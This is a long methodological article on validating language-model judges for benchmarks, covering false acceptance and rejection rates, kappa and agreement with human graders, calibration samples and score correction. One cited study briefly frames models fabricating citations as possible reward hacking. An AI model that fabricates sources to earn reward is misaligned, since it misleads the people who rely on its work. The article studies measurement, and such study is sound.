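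The judges in *No Free Labels* are from 2024 or earlier. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models, including newer ones such as Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3.5 9B, grade answers to reasoning questions with and without the reference. On a set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, Gemma 4's false acceptance and false rejection rates added up to 0.094 when it had the reference. That puts the slope in the earlier formula at about 0.91, close to a perfect judge's slope of 1.

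On a harder set without references, all seven judges accepted wrong answers at least as often as correct ones. The slope was therefore zero or negative, so a better system would have scored the same as a worse one or lower. This result is fragile because the hard set contained only about 24 correct answers, the largest judge had 32 billion parameters, and Zhang and Martinez switched off extended reasoning wherever they could. A frontier model that reasons at length should do better.

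So the claim holds fairly well without a reference but mostly fails with a good one. Newer judges can solve more questions, so they can grade more of them without a reference. However, developers of new benchmarks look for questions that the best current systems get wrong. A judge no stronger than those systems will probably get many of the same questions wrong, and those are the ones for which it most needs a correct reference.

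### Strict judges and generous ones

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) studied feedback on student programs and found that judges accepted over 96 percent of the correct outputs but rejected under 25 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, a judge would overrate any system with a true accuracy below about 95 percent. By contrast, most of the judge's errors in *Beyond Case Law*, the Korean legal benchmark, were rejections of correct answers.

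Differences between the tasks may explain much of this contrast. Good feedback on a program can take many forms, so the judge seldom has a single stored answer to compare it with. To catch a wrong comment, the judge has to trace what the code does, and a comment that misdiagnoses a bug can sound as sensible as one that gets it right. If the judge accepts whatever it can't fault, it will approve nearly all the correct feedback and most of the wrong feedback. On legal questions, the judge can make the opposite error, because an official answer may include conditions and details that the question didn't strictly require. A judge that treats the official answer as a checklist will reject a correct but shorter answer.

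A judge can also be too strict by penalizing an answer for saying more than its sources. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tests systems that answer questions using Canadian case law, and its judge checks whether the source documents support each claim. In a sample of about 25 claims that the judge had marked unsupported, around 40 percent of the verdicts were too harsh. One of the rejected claims appeared in no source document, but it didn't need to, because it was an introductory sentence restating that the inquiry concerned a part-time employee who had left after a cut in hours. The sample included only rejected claims, so it can't show how many unsupported claims the judge accepted.

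A reference helps a judge when it states the only acceptable answer, but it can make the judge worse when many different answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* gave a judge a reference summary to use when looking for errors in other summaries, and the judge marked more correct sentences as wrong. The increase was statistically significant under one way of scoring (p = 0.047) but not under another (p = 0.133). This evidence is weak, though the paper's conclusion fits the legal examples.

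This doesn't explain every case, because judges also differ in how strict they are. On μ-MATH, where every judge is given the definite right answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking still accepted 29 percent of the wrong solutions, while DeepSeek-R1 accepted 8 percent. Models from the same family seem to be similarly strict. The GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 models were conservative and the Qwen models lenient, which Chernyshev and colleagues attribute largely to their training data.

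### Errors that depend on the author

A judge's accuracy can also depend on which system wrote the answer. In μ-MATH, all four models answered the same 271 problems, so the choice of problems can't explain why a judge grades one model's solutions more accurately than another's. Chernyshev and colleagues measure accuracy with an F1 score out of 100, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. The best judge, o1, scored 94.4 on solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but 86.1 on those by Qwen2.5 72B. Most of the other judges also scored higher on Llama's solutions, and the differences were largest for small judges with a simple prompt.

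One possible reason is that Llama was by far the weakest of the four models that wrote solutions, solving only a third of U-MATH's text problems, so its mistakes may have been easier to spot. If so, the answers of better systems will be harder to grade, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to compare the best ones. The F1 scores don't show whether the extra errors on Qwen's solutions were false acceptances or false rejections, so it isn't clear whether they would raise or lower Qwen's reported accuracy.

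Judges can also favor their own answers, though references seem to reduce this. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The difference was especially large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and a human-written reference narrowed it. Chernyshev and colleagues, whose judges always had the reference, saw no noticeable favoritism. Choosing a judge that isn't among the systems under test doesn't guarantee that it will grade them all equally well. o1 wrote none of the μ-MATH solutions, but its F1 score as a judge still varied by more than eight points depending on which model wrote the solutions.

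## What agreement with human graders shows

A judge's error rates depend on the task, the reference answers and the systems it grades, so developers have to measure them for each benchmark by having people grade some of the same answers. Papers usually report the comparison as one number: raw agreement, Cohen's kappa or a correlation. Any of these can be fairly high even when the judge's scores are badly wrong.

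### One judge, three statistics

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and human graders find 900 of the answers correct. The judge accepts all 900 but also accepts 80 of the 100 wrong answers.

| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 900 | 80 | 980 |
| Judge: wrong | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers that the judge and the human graders grade the same way. Here it is 920 out of 1,000, or 92 percent, but a program that accepted every answer would reach 90 percent. The judge's specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects, is only 20 percent. As a result, the judge gives a score of 98 percent when the true accuracy is 90 percent.

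Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Imagine shuffling the judge's verdicts among the answers, so that it still accepts 98 percent of them but without regard to what they say. Both sides would then say "correct" on 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2 percent of the answers and "wrong" on 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2 percent, which makes an expected agreement of 88.4 percent. With observed agreement pₒ and expected agreement pₑ, kappa is

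$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.884}{1 - 0.884} \approx 0.31$$

The judge agreed with the human graders on 92.0% of items, but chance alone would produce 88.4% agreement. The judge therefore gained only 3.6 of the 11.6 points available above chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.31. In this case, kappa is a much better warning about the judge than raw agreement is.

A correlation measures whether two sets of grades rise and fall together. It is 0.43 for the verdicts in the table, but researchers mostly use it for ratings on a scale, where it doesn't show whether a judge is uniformly harsh or lenient. If a judge rates every answer one point lower than people do, the correlation is 1, although the two never give the same rating. This difference doesn't affect a ranking, but it makes the absolute scores wrong.

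None of the three measures how far a judge will move the reported score. The judge in *Beyond Case Law*, the Korean legal benchmark, had a kappa of about 0.74 (calculated from the paper's table of verdicts), far better than 0.31. It still moved the score by 9.9 points, more than the 8 points for the judge above, because nearly all its errors were false rejections.

### High agreement, few errors caught

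*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026) reports a pattern in real data close to the one in this table. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is supposed to be acceptable. A language model passes if it gives that sentence the higher probability. Some pairs are faulty because native speakers don't share the intended preference, so developers pay people to check them. Tang and Qu tested whether language models could check the pairs instead.

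Tang and Qu used 348 English sentence pairs from the BLiMP benchmark, each of which about 20 people had already judged. On 19 of the pairs, at most half of those people chose the sentence that BLiMP's developers had marked as acceptable. A good validator should flag these pairs. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna each chose which sentence in every pair was more natural, and Tang and Qu compared the models' choices with those of people they had held out for this comparison.

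| Validator | Agreement with the held-out majority | Faulty pairs caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| The three models | 93.7–95.3% | 9–20% |

The models agreed with the majority more often than a panel of five people did, but caught less than half as many faulty pairs as one person working alone. This is possible because 329 of the 348 pairs were sound, so a validator that approved every pair would agree with the majority about 94.5 percent of the time without catching any faulty ones.

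With only 19 faulty pairs, the exact percentages are unreliable. On a larger French set with 112 faulty pairs, the same models caught 38 to 46 percent, close to the 50 percent that one person caught. The validators' errors were also systematic. Tang and Qu ran ten smaller language models on the pairs that most people supported. The models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the pairs that a Gemini-based filter had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting every flagged pair raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random changed nothing. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed. Language models seem to find the same sentences hard, so a benchmark developer who uses one to filter the test removes questions that the others would have failed.

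### Why kappa moves with the share of correct answers

Kappa was useful in the worked example, but it depends on the system being graded as well as on the judge. In the table below, two judges have constant error rates, and only the system they grade changes. The lenient judge is the one from the worked example, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.2. The balanced judge has 0.9 for both.

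| True accuracy | Lenient judge: agreement | Lenient judge: kappa | Balanced judge: agreement | Balanced judge: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 0.05 | 90% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.20 | 90% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.31 | 90% | 0.59 |
| 98% | 98.4% | 0.33 | 90% | 0.24 |

The cause is visible if one writes kappa in terms of the true accuracy θ, the reported score p and the two error rates:

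$$\kappa = \frac{2\,\theta(1-\theta)\,(q_0+q_1-1)}{\theta(1-p)+(1-\theta)p}$$

The factor q₀ + q₁ − 1, the slope from the earlier formula, is a property of the judge, but everything else depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers.

*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) repeats the common criticism that kappa falls as the share of positive cases moves away from 50 percent. This is true of the balanced judge, but the lenient judge's kappa keeps rising as the share of correct answers grows. When 98 percent of the answers are correct, the lenient judge has the higher kappa, though it accepts four out of five wrong answers. There is therefore no simple rule for adjusting a kappa measured on one system before applying it to another.

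Some researchers respond by choosing a different statistic. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because one answer is far more common than the other in its validation sets, and reports raw agreement alongside two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it adds no information. The judge in the worked example can barely recognize a wrong answer, yet its PABAK of 0.84 and AC1 of 0.91 look excellent. When wrong answers are rare, a low kappa may be the only sign of this problem in the report.

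Sensitivity and specificity avoid the difficulty because each measures the judge on only one kind of answer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing judges by the average of the two, which ranks them in the same order as the slope. In one of its examples, two judges looked for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained one. Judge A caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has higher raw agreement (90 percent to 85) and kappa (0.42 to 0.38), but A has the higher slope (0.61 to 0.49).

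A's larger slope preserves more of a true difference between systems, but its verdicts also vary more from one response to the next. Near this rate of violations, the two judges would need almost exactly the same number of responses to detect a small difference between two systems, so A is less clearly better for comparing systems than Collot and colleagues conclude. In their simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best of three judges 75 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for raw agreement. But they drew each judge's error rates at random from the whole range between 0 and 1, so many of the simulated judges were worse than guessing.

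Any single number therefore reflects a choice about which errors matter. Publishing both error rates, with the number of answers behind each, lets readers make that choice themselves. In the worked example, both fit in one line: "The judge accepted 900 of 900 correct answers and rejected 20 of 100 wrong ones."

### Twenty-one judges on three tests

The largest comparison of these statistics, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), ran 21 judges from nine providers on three tests and collected about 541,000 judgements. MT-Bench uses people's preferences between chat responses, JudgeBench has pairs in which one response is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs of chosen and rejected responses. In each test the judge compares two responses, so the results apply more directly to pairwise judging than to grading against a reference answer.

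On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, agreed with people 84.9 percent of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (the first response, the second, or a tie). If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 84.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because Norman and colleagues excluded comparisons that people had called ties from raw agreement but appear to have kept them for kappa.

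The other tests have two possible verdicts, and the gap between raw agreement and kappa on them mostly follows from how kappa is calculated. When two verdicts are equally common, chance agreement is 50 percent, kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one, and the gap equals the share of disagreements. A judge that agrees 94 percent of the time should have a kappa of about 0.88, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on RewardBench. The average gap was about 10 points on RewardBench and 24 on JudgeBench, where the judges made more mistakes. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, lists a study with 80 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which is also close to this rule. A large gap is therefore not evidence of a hidden defect in the judge. When two verdicts are equally common, 80 percent agreement is only 60 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

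The judges' rankings are more informative. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 20th out of 21 on JudgeBench, and eleven judges moved by at least four places between the tests. Some of this movement is noise, since all the MT-Bench kappas lay between 0.38 and 0.51 and neighboring judges were typically less than 0.01 apart. The JudgeBench kappas were more spread out, from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 on MT-Bench but had less than half its kappa on JudgeBench. A judge that predicts which chat response people will like may be poor at telling a right answer from a wrong one, so a developer who needs correctness graded should test the judge on correctness.

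Norman and colleagues also found judges that were both consistent and biased. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts on MT-Bench, the highest of the judges they tested for this, but swapping the order of the two responses changed 19 percent of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37 percent on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern. Rerunning a judge can't replace human labels, because a judge that always preferred the first response would be perfectly repeatable but useless.

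Agreement among several judges isn't a substitute for agreement with human graders. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) rewrote rating rubrics to make them clearer and had five judges use both versions. The clearer rubrics increased the judges' agreement with each other but not with people.

### How closely people agree

Human graders disagree with one another, so even an ideal judge won't match every human label. This suggests that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

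*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 54 judges. Three people and each judge scored 1,994 answers against reference answers, giving each answer 0, half a point or a full point. The three people had an average kappa of 0.801 with each other. Han and colleagues calculated each judge's kappa with each person separately and averaged the results, so judges were compared with individual people, as the human graders were. They placed 23 judges within the normal human range of agreement and four above it.

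Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, but nine of these failed the kappa test, including GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.82 and a kappa of 0.73. The boundary of the human range is uncertain, however, because Han and colleagues set it at one standard deviation, which they estimated from only three pairs of people. With a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, 33 judges would have passed instead of 27.

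Many studies make a less even comparison, measuring the judge against the average or majority of several people but measuring the people against each other one by one. Suppose three graders are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82 percent of the time. The majority of the three is right 97.2 percent of the time, because two correct graders outvote one who is wrong. A judge that is also right 90 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, will agree with one grader on 82 percent of the answers but with the majority on 88 percent. It will appear six points better than a person even though it is equally accurate.

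The same thing happens with ratings on a scale. If R₁ is the correlation between two single raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

and no judge can be expected to correlate with that average above the square root of R_k. In *SummEval*, a collection of rated summaries, two single experts correlate at about 0.56 on coherence. A judge that captured the experts' shared opinion perfectly would reach 0.75 against one expert and 0.89 against the average of three. A judge at 0.65 against the average would therefore beat the figure for two experts and still fall far short of what is possible.

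In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) found that their judges agreed with people more than the people agreed with each other on 198 rated responses. They suggest that averaging three human ratings was the likely reason.

In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five experts check a GPT-5.4-mini judge that decides whether a proposed formula respects scientific constraints. The judge's kappa with the experts' majority was 0.82, and the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91. Huang and colleagues count this as within the human range. But it is easier to agree with a majority than with a single expert, and the judge only just reached the bottom of the range, so its agreement with single experts would probably have fallen below it. The judge may still be good enough for the purpose,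 but this result isn't evidence of human-level grading.

To make the comparison fair, researchers can compare the judge with each person separately, as Han and colleagues did, or score judges and people against the same held-out panel, as Tang and Qu did.

Even in a fair comparison, a judge can agree with people more than people agree with each other. The four judges above the human range in *Judge's Verdict* had kappas between 0.804 and 0.813. Han and colleagues say the judges may make fewer careless mistakes than a person does, or may give the most common grade and miss subtleties over which careful people differ. Agreement figures can't distinguish between these explanations, and a lead of 0.01 over the human average is too small to support a strong conclusion.

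### Which people

Validating a judge by its agreement with people also assumes that the people are measuring the right thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) tested this using the same *SummEval* collection, in which three experts and five crowdworkers rated 1,600 summaries on four qualities, such as coherence and relevance. Depending on the quality, the ratings from a judge built on Qwen2.5-32B had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' ratings.

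Carelessness probably doesn't explain why the crowdworkers disagreed with the judge, because their ratings were consistent with one another. One crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at about 0.62. But their ratings varied with the article being summarised and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they were useless for ranking systems. The experts' average ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. A developer who had hired only crowdworkers would have found good agreement among them and rejected a judge that tracked expert opinion fairly well.

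This is one collection, and the experts had an advantage, since they saw each other's ratings before a second round. Narayanan doesn't claim that either group is right. Judging the quality of a summary also leaves more room for such a split than checking whether an answer equals 4. But people can also agree on a wrong grade for a factual question, particularly if they all work from the same faulty reference answer. High agreement shows that graders apply the same standard. To judge whether that standard is the right one, a reader needs to know who the graders were and what information they had.

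### Answers with more than one defensible grade

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that on many items, graders can disagree without either having made a mistake. Whether an online comment is toxic can depend on context the grader doesn't have, or on how one reads the word "toxic". A single careful grader may consider both grades reasonable. If the form allows only one, the grader has to pick, and the label doesn't show that the other grade also seemed reasonable.

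Suppose 100 people must each label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic", and 40 choose "toxic". The other 60 may all think "toxic" is plainly wrong, or 30 of them may find both labels acceptable. In the first case 40 percent of the people find "toxic" acceptable, and in the second case 70 percent do. A moderator who removes comments when most people find "toxic" acceptable should keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second. The labels are identical in both cases, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that no analysis of such labels alone can tell the two cases apart.

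This distorts the choice of a judge because people and models label ambiguous comments differently. A judge may find the same comments ambiguous as people do but lean toward "toxic" where people lean toward "not toxic", and kappa will count every such case as an error. Another judge may share people's habit of picking "not toxic" when unsure but disagree with them about which comments are ambiguous, and it will look better than it is.

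Guerdan and colleagues measured the consequences with eight models on eleven rating tasks. They asked each model for a single grade and, separately, for every grade that could reasonably apply. On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the measure was agreement with labels from people who had to choose one grade. When the measure used sets of acceptable grades instead, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30 percent less consistent with people's.

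The 30 percent figure depends on an assumption about which other grades people would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues had to model this because the existing data contained only forced human labels. They varied the assumed amount of hidden doubt over the range they had observed in the models. The result shows how badly the selection of a judge can go wrong, but not how often it does. Their remedy is to collect both kinds of label for a small set of items. In their simulations, 100 items were enough to recover most of the loss.

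Guerdan and colleagues' theory suggests that much of this doesn't carry over to questions with one right answer. The information loss disappears when the instructions specify how to grade every doubtful case, and a reference answer with a clear matching rule comes close to that. If the reference is "4", no reasonable reading makes "5" correct. At the other extreme, *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that experts' agreement on exact scores was often near zero, which left no common grade for a judge to match.

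But even when a question has one right answer, it can be unclear what grade a response deserves, as in the earlier case of "December" and "December 20", or when a response adds a doubtful remark to a correct answer. Han and colleagues' graders had reference answers and training, yet their agreement with each other reached a kappa of only 0.801. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness and some from real doubt about what deserves half a point, but the kappa doesn't show how much comes from each.

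*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) is a very small study in which three examiners and three language models graded the same 15 Thai bar-exam essay answers. The examiners agreed with each other at an average weighted kappa of 0.47, and the models at 0.71. Most of the difference came from three answers that depended on a point the regulation doesn't address. Without those three, the two groups were about equally consistent, at 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models on a related measure. The models' higher agreement on the full set therefore doesn't prove that they were better graders, since they may simply have filled the gap in the regulation in the same way.

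Developers of short-answer benchmarks can remove much of this doubt by writing down rules for such cases before grading begins. Where doubt remains, they can let graders mark an answer as open to more than one grade. *Beyond correlation* (2024) recommends reporting a judge's agreement separately for items on which people were certain and items on which they were not, because an overall figure can hide a judge's failures. A judge that departs from the human label on an answer every grader found clear has almost certainly made an error, but if the answer split the graders, the fault may lie in the question.

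## Running a validation study and correcting the score

A validation study measures a judge's sensitivity and specificity on the benchmark where developers will use it. People grade a calibration sample, which is a set of answers the judge has also graded, and the researchers compare the two sets of grades. They can use the same comparison to correct the published score. The comparison is simple arithmetic, so the quality of the study depends mostly on which answers the researchers pick and what the graders are allowed to see.

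### Fixing the rule and drawing the sample

A validation study starts with a written rule for doubtful cases, such as rounding, vague dates and responses that offer two answers. Without one, human graders will settle these cases differently, and some of those differences will look like errors by the judge. The graders and the judge should follow the same rule. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues gave their human graders the same instructions as their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which compares each answer with a reference answer. Their benchmark contains 2,225 data-analysis requests in 68 long tasks.

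The judge's prompt has to be final too. Arawjo observes that developers of judging tools rarely separate the data they use to adjust a judge from the data they use to validate it. If a developer reads the errors in a sample, rewrites the prompt and measures the judge again on the same sample, the measured error rates will be lower than the judge's true error rates, so a revised judge needs a fresh sample.

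The sample should cover easy and hard questions. It should also include answers from every system the benchmark will rank, because a judge's error rates can differ between systems. A random draw is simplest, but it may contain very few wrong answers. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, 200 random answers include only about ten wrong ones, and the estimate of specificity depends entirely on those ten.

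*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a pipeline that included a language-model judge to sort citations into real and fabricated ones. The pipeline agreed with hand-checked labels 96 percent of the time, above the pre-registered minimum of 90 percent, but this result couldn't rule out a judge that called every citation real. The author therefore drew a second sample of 150 citations, chosen to include more fabrications. Of these, 73 were fabricated according to the human labels, and the judge caught 78 percent of them.

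Adding extra hard or rare cases to the sample is good practice, provided that the researchers correct for it by weighting the results. In *Tampered ML* (2026), experts checked the validity of a sample of benchmark questions that deliberately overrepresented those that baseline models had found difficult. The researchers then weighted each difficulty group by its share of the full benchmark. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends the same approach for individual items, so that an item with a one-in-ten chance of entering the sample counts ten times. Without weights, a judge that makes most of its mistakes on the riskiest content will seem better or worse than it is, depending on how much of that content the sample contains.

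### From verdict counts to sensitivity and specificity

Xu and colleagues drew 450 answers for their audit, 90 from each of five systems and 75 from each of six subject areas. They also balanced the sample by verdict, with 225 answers the judge had accepted and 225 it had rejected. Human graders disagreed with 31 of the verdicts, 22 of them false acceptances and 9 false rejections.

| | People: correct | People: wrong | Total |
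|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Judge: wrong | 9 | 212 | 221 |

(The published counts add up to 229 and 221 rather than 225 each. The difference is too small to matter here.)

Because the researchers chose how many accepted and rejected answers to include, the sample directly measures the error rate for each kind of verdict. Of the judge's acceptances, 9.6 percent were wrong, and of its rejections, 4.1 percent were wrong. The table's columns give a sensitivity of 207/216, or 95.8 percent, and a specificity of 212/234, or 90.6 percent, but neither figure is right for the whole benchmark, since both depend on the mix of verdicts the researchers chose. Calculating the correct sensitivity and specificity from the error rates also requires the share of answers the judge accepts on the full benchmark.

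The five systems' average score was 41.0 percent, so out of every 1,000 answers the judge accepted about 410 and rejected 590. Applying the two error rates gives:

| Per 1,000 answers | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 371 | 39 | 410 |
| Judge: wrong | 24 | 566 | 590 |

The columns now give a sensitivity of 371/395 and a specificity of 566/605, both close to 94 percent. The table also gives an estimate of the systems' average true accuracy, 39.5 percent, 1.5 points below the reported average.

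The adjustment is small because the judge accepted 41 percent of all answers, which isn't far from the 50 percent in the sample. If the judge had instead accepted 900 of every 1,000 answers and the audit had produced the same counts, it would have accepted about 86 wrong answers and rejected only 96. Its specificity would then be 53 percent, although the unweighted columns would still give 91 percent.

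The adjusted figures are still approximate. A full calculation would also correct for the overrepresentation of sports, which accounts for 3 of the 68 tasks but a sixth of the audited answers. Xu and colleagues report the judge's errors only in total, so readers can't make this adjustment themselves or check whether the judge treated the five systems alike. A breakdown by system wouldn't show much anyway, because the 22 false acceptances average between four and five per system.

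### Hidden verdicts and second graders

Graders shouldn't see the judge's verdict, because people tend to go along with a grade they can already see. Xu and colleagues hid both the verdict and the judge's reasoning in their audit. A separate exercise in the same paper suggests how large this effect can be. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had labelled the cause of each wrong answer, and people checked two sets of 200 labels. They agreed with 81.5 percent of the labels when the labels were hidden, and with 89.0 percent when they could see the labels and the supporting evidence. The two sets contained different cases, which may explain some of the gap, but the second set was chosen to include borderline cases, which should have lowered agreement.

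Showing labellers the judge's verdict is a mistake that is hard to repair later. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed the verdict. The researchers relabelled 59 items with the verdict hidden and reproduced 94.9 percent of the original labels. However, the new form also listed partly different candidate answers, so, as they acknowledge, the relabelling didn't measure the effect of seeing the verdict.

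Two people should grade each answer independently. Many studies use only one grader, including Xu and colleagues' and *Tampered ML*. *Tampered ML* used one so that its few available experts could cover more questions. This trade-off is reasonable when a sample has similar numbers of correct and wrong answers, but it can cause serious errors when one kind is rare.

Suppose a sample has 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and the judge grades all of them perfectly. A careful person who mislabels 5 percent of each kind will label 45 correct answers as wrong and 5 wrong answers as correct, which leaves 140 answers with the human label "wrong". The judge rejected only 95 of these, so its specificity appears to be 68 percent when it is really 100 percent. If a second, equally careful person grades independently, both will make the same mistake on only two or three answers. If they then settle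 their disagreements correctly, the judge's measured specificity rises to about 98 percent.

The two graders can settle disputes by discussion or pass them to a third person, still without seeing the judge's verdict. Rechecking only the answers on which the human label and the judge disagree saves money but biases the result. It corrects human mistakes that count against the judge but leaves those that match the judge's own mistakes, so measured agreement can only go up. A fairer method is to also recheck some answers on which they agreed, without telling the reviewers which are which.

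### Reporting the errors and reading them

The report should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each system, with the number of answers used to calculate each, because a single figure for net bias can hide errors that cancel out. In the recommender study, the judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which moved the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. The same error rates could move it much further on a system with a different mix of correct and wrong answers.

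Somebody should also read the disagreements one by one, since they often have a common cause. In the citation study, the judge could overrule a stricter automatic checker, and a sceptical reader would expect it to do so too generously. In fact it was right in 43 of 45 such cases. Most of its errors were false alarms. Of 60 citations it had marked as fabricated, 12 were real, and this finding led the author to rerun the judge with a correction. (The author also supplied all the human labels, so there was no second opinion on any of them.)

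Some disagreements occur because the reference answer is faulty. People who grade only against the reference, as in the LongDS audit, will rarely detect this, and neither will the judge. At least one grader should therefore have access to the source material or be able to work out the answer independently.

### Comparing with exact match

Human grading is expensive, so researchers can run two cheaper checks first. One compares the judge's grades with a program's on answers that a program can grade.

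Park and colleagues did this for KCSAT-ML, their Korean mathematics benchmark. Of the 339 questions in the core set they used to test systems, 227 have whole-number answers, and the systems had produced 95,072 responses to those 227 questions. A rule-based program found a final answer in 70,431 of the responses and compared it with the reference answer. The program and the judge agreed on 99.31 percent of these.

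The program and the judge disagreed on 483 responses. The program had four ways of finding the final answer. Two were unambiguous, because they applied when the response was nothing but the answer or when the system had put the answer in a box. On these responses, the program and the judge disagreed only 20 times in 44,982. The other two were guesses, which took a number from a phrase that looked like an answer or from the last line. They produced the remaining 463 disagreements, typically because the program had picked up an intermediate result from a long derivation. So most of the apparent judge errors were probably errors by the program.

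This is strong evidence that the judge can compare whole numbers, but much weaker evidence about the benchmark as a whole, because the check works only on answers that hardly need a judge. It didn't cover the other 112 core questions, whose answers include fractions and algebraic expressions, or the quarter of responses in which the rules found no final answer. Those cases are harder to grade, so a developer could use exact match for the easy answers and save the human labels for the rest.

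### Feeding the judge wrong answers

The other easy check is to write deliberately wrong answers and count how many the judge accepts. Nobody has to grade these answers, because whoever wrote them already knows they are wrong.

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) applied this to LoCoMo, a widely cited benchmark of long-term memory. Its questions are about long conversations, and GPT-4o mini grades the answers against a reference. Penfield Labs wrote an on-topic but wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions and graded it with the judge and prompts that published evaluations had used. The judge rejected about 89 percent of answers with specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted about 63 percent of vague answers that identified the right topic and left out every detail the question asked for. A memory system would produce such vague answers if it found the right conversation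 but retrieved nothing useful from it.

Penfield, the auditor, has a commercial interest in the result. It makes a product that gives AI assistants persistent memory, and the software-review site G2 lists a free trial and a Pro plan on its *Penfield Memory* page. Competing memory products report their scores on LoCoMo, so Penfield may benefit if people stop trusting the benchmark. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and anyone can rerun the test because the company has published its scripts and every error it found.

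If a judge accepts all correct answers and 63 percent of wrong ones for every system, a true gap of 10 points appears as 3.7, which is harder to detect but still has the right sign. Penfield Labs therefore goes too far in arguing that, because the judge accepts 63 percent of intentionally wrong answers, score differences smaller than 63 points can't be interpreted.

The judge's error rate on real answers may differ from 63 percent because it depends on how many of a system's wrong answers are vague. If one in five is vague and the rest contain specific errors, the judge's specificity is 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.89, or about 79 percent. If all of them are vague, it is 37 percent. The same judge would therefore have different error rates on two systems that differ in how often their wrong answers are vague. The test exposes a weakness, but only a sample of real answers can show how often systems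 benefit from it. The test also doesn't measure sensitivity, which a developer could check just as easily by rewording the reference answers and counting how many the judge rejects.

Penfield Labs also checked the answer key and found errors in 99 of the 1,540 entries, or 6.4 percent. In one, the reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", though the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The car's name comes from a search phrase used to find a stock photo, and no memory system receives that phrase.

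### Correcting the score

Once researchers know a judge's error rates, they can estimate what the score would have been without the errors. The earlier formula for the reported score was p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀). Subtracting 1 − q₀ from both sides and dividing by the slope, q₀ + q₁ − 1, gives an estimate of the true accuracy:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

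Suppose a judge accepts 650 of a system's 1,000 answers, so p is 0.65. In the calibration sample, it accepted 95 of 100 correct answers and rejected 80 of 100 wrong ones. The corrected score is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{0.65 + 0.80 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.45}{0.75} = 0.60$$

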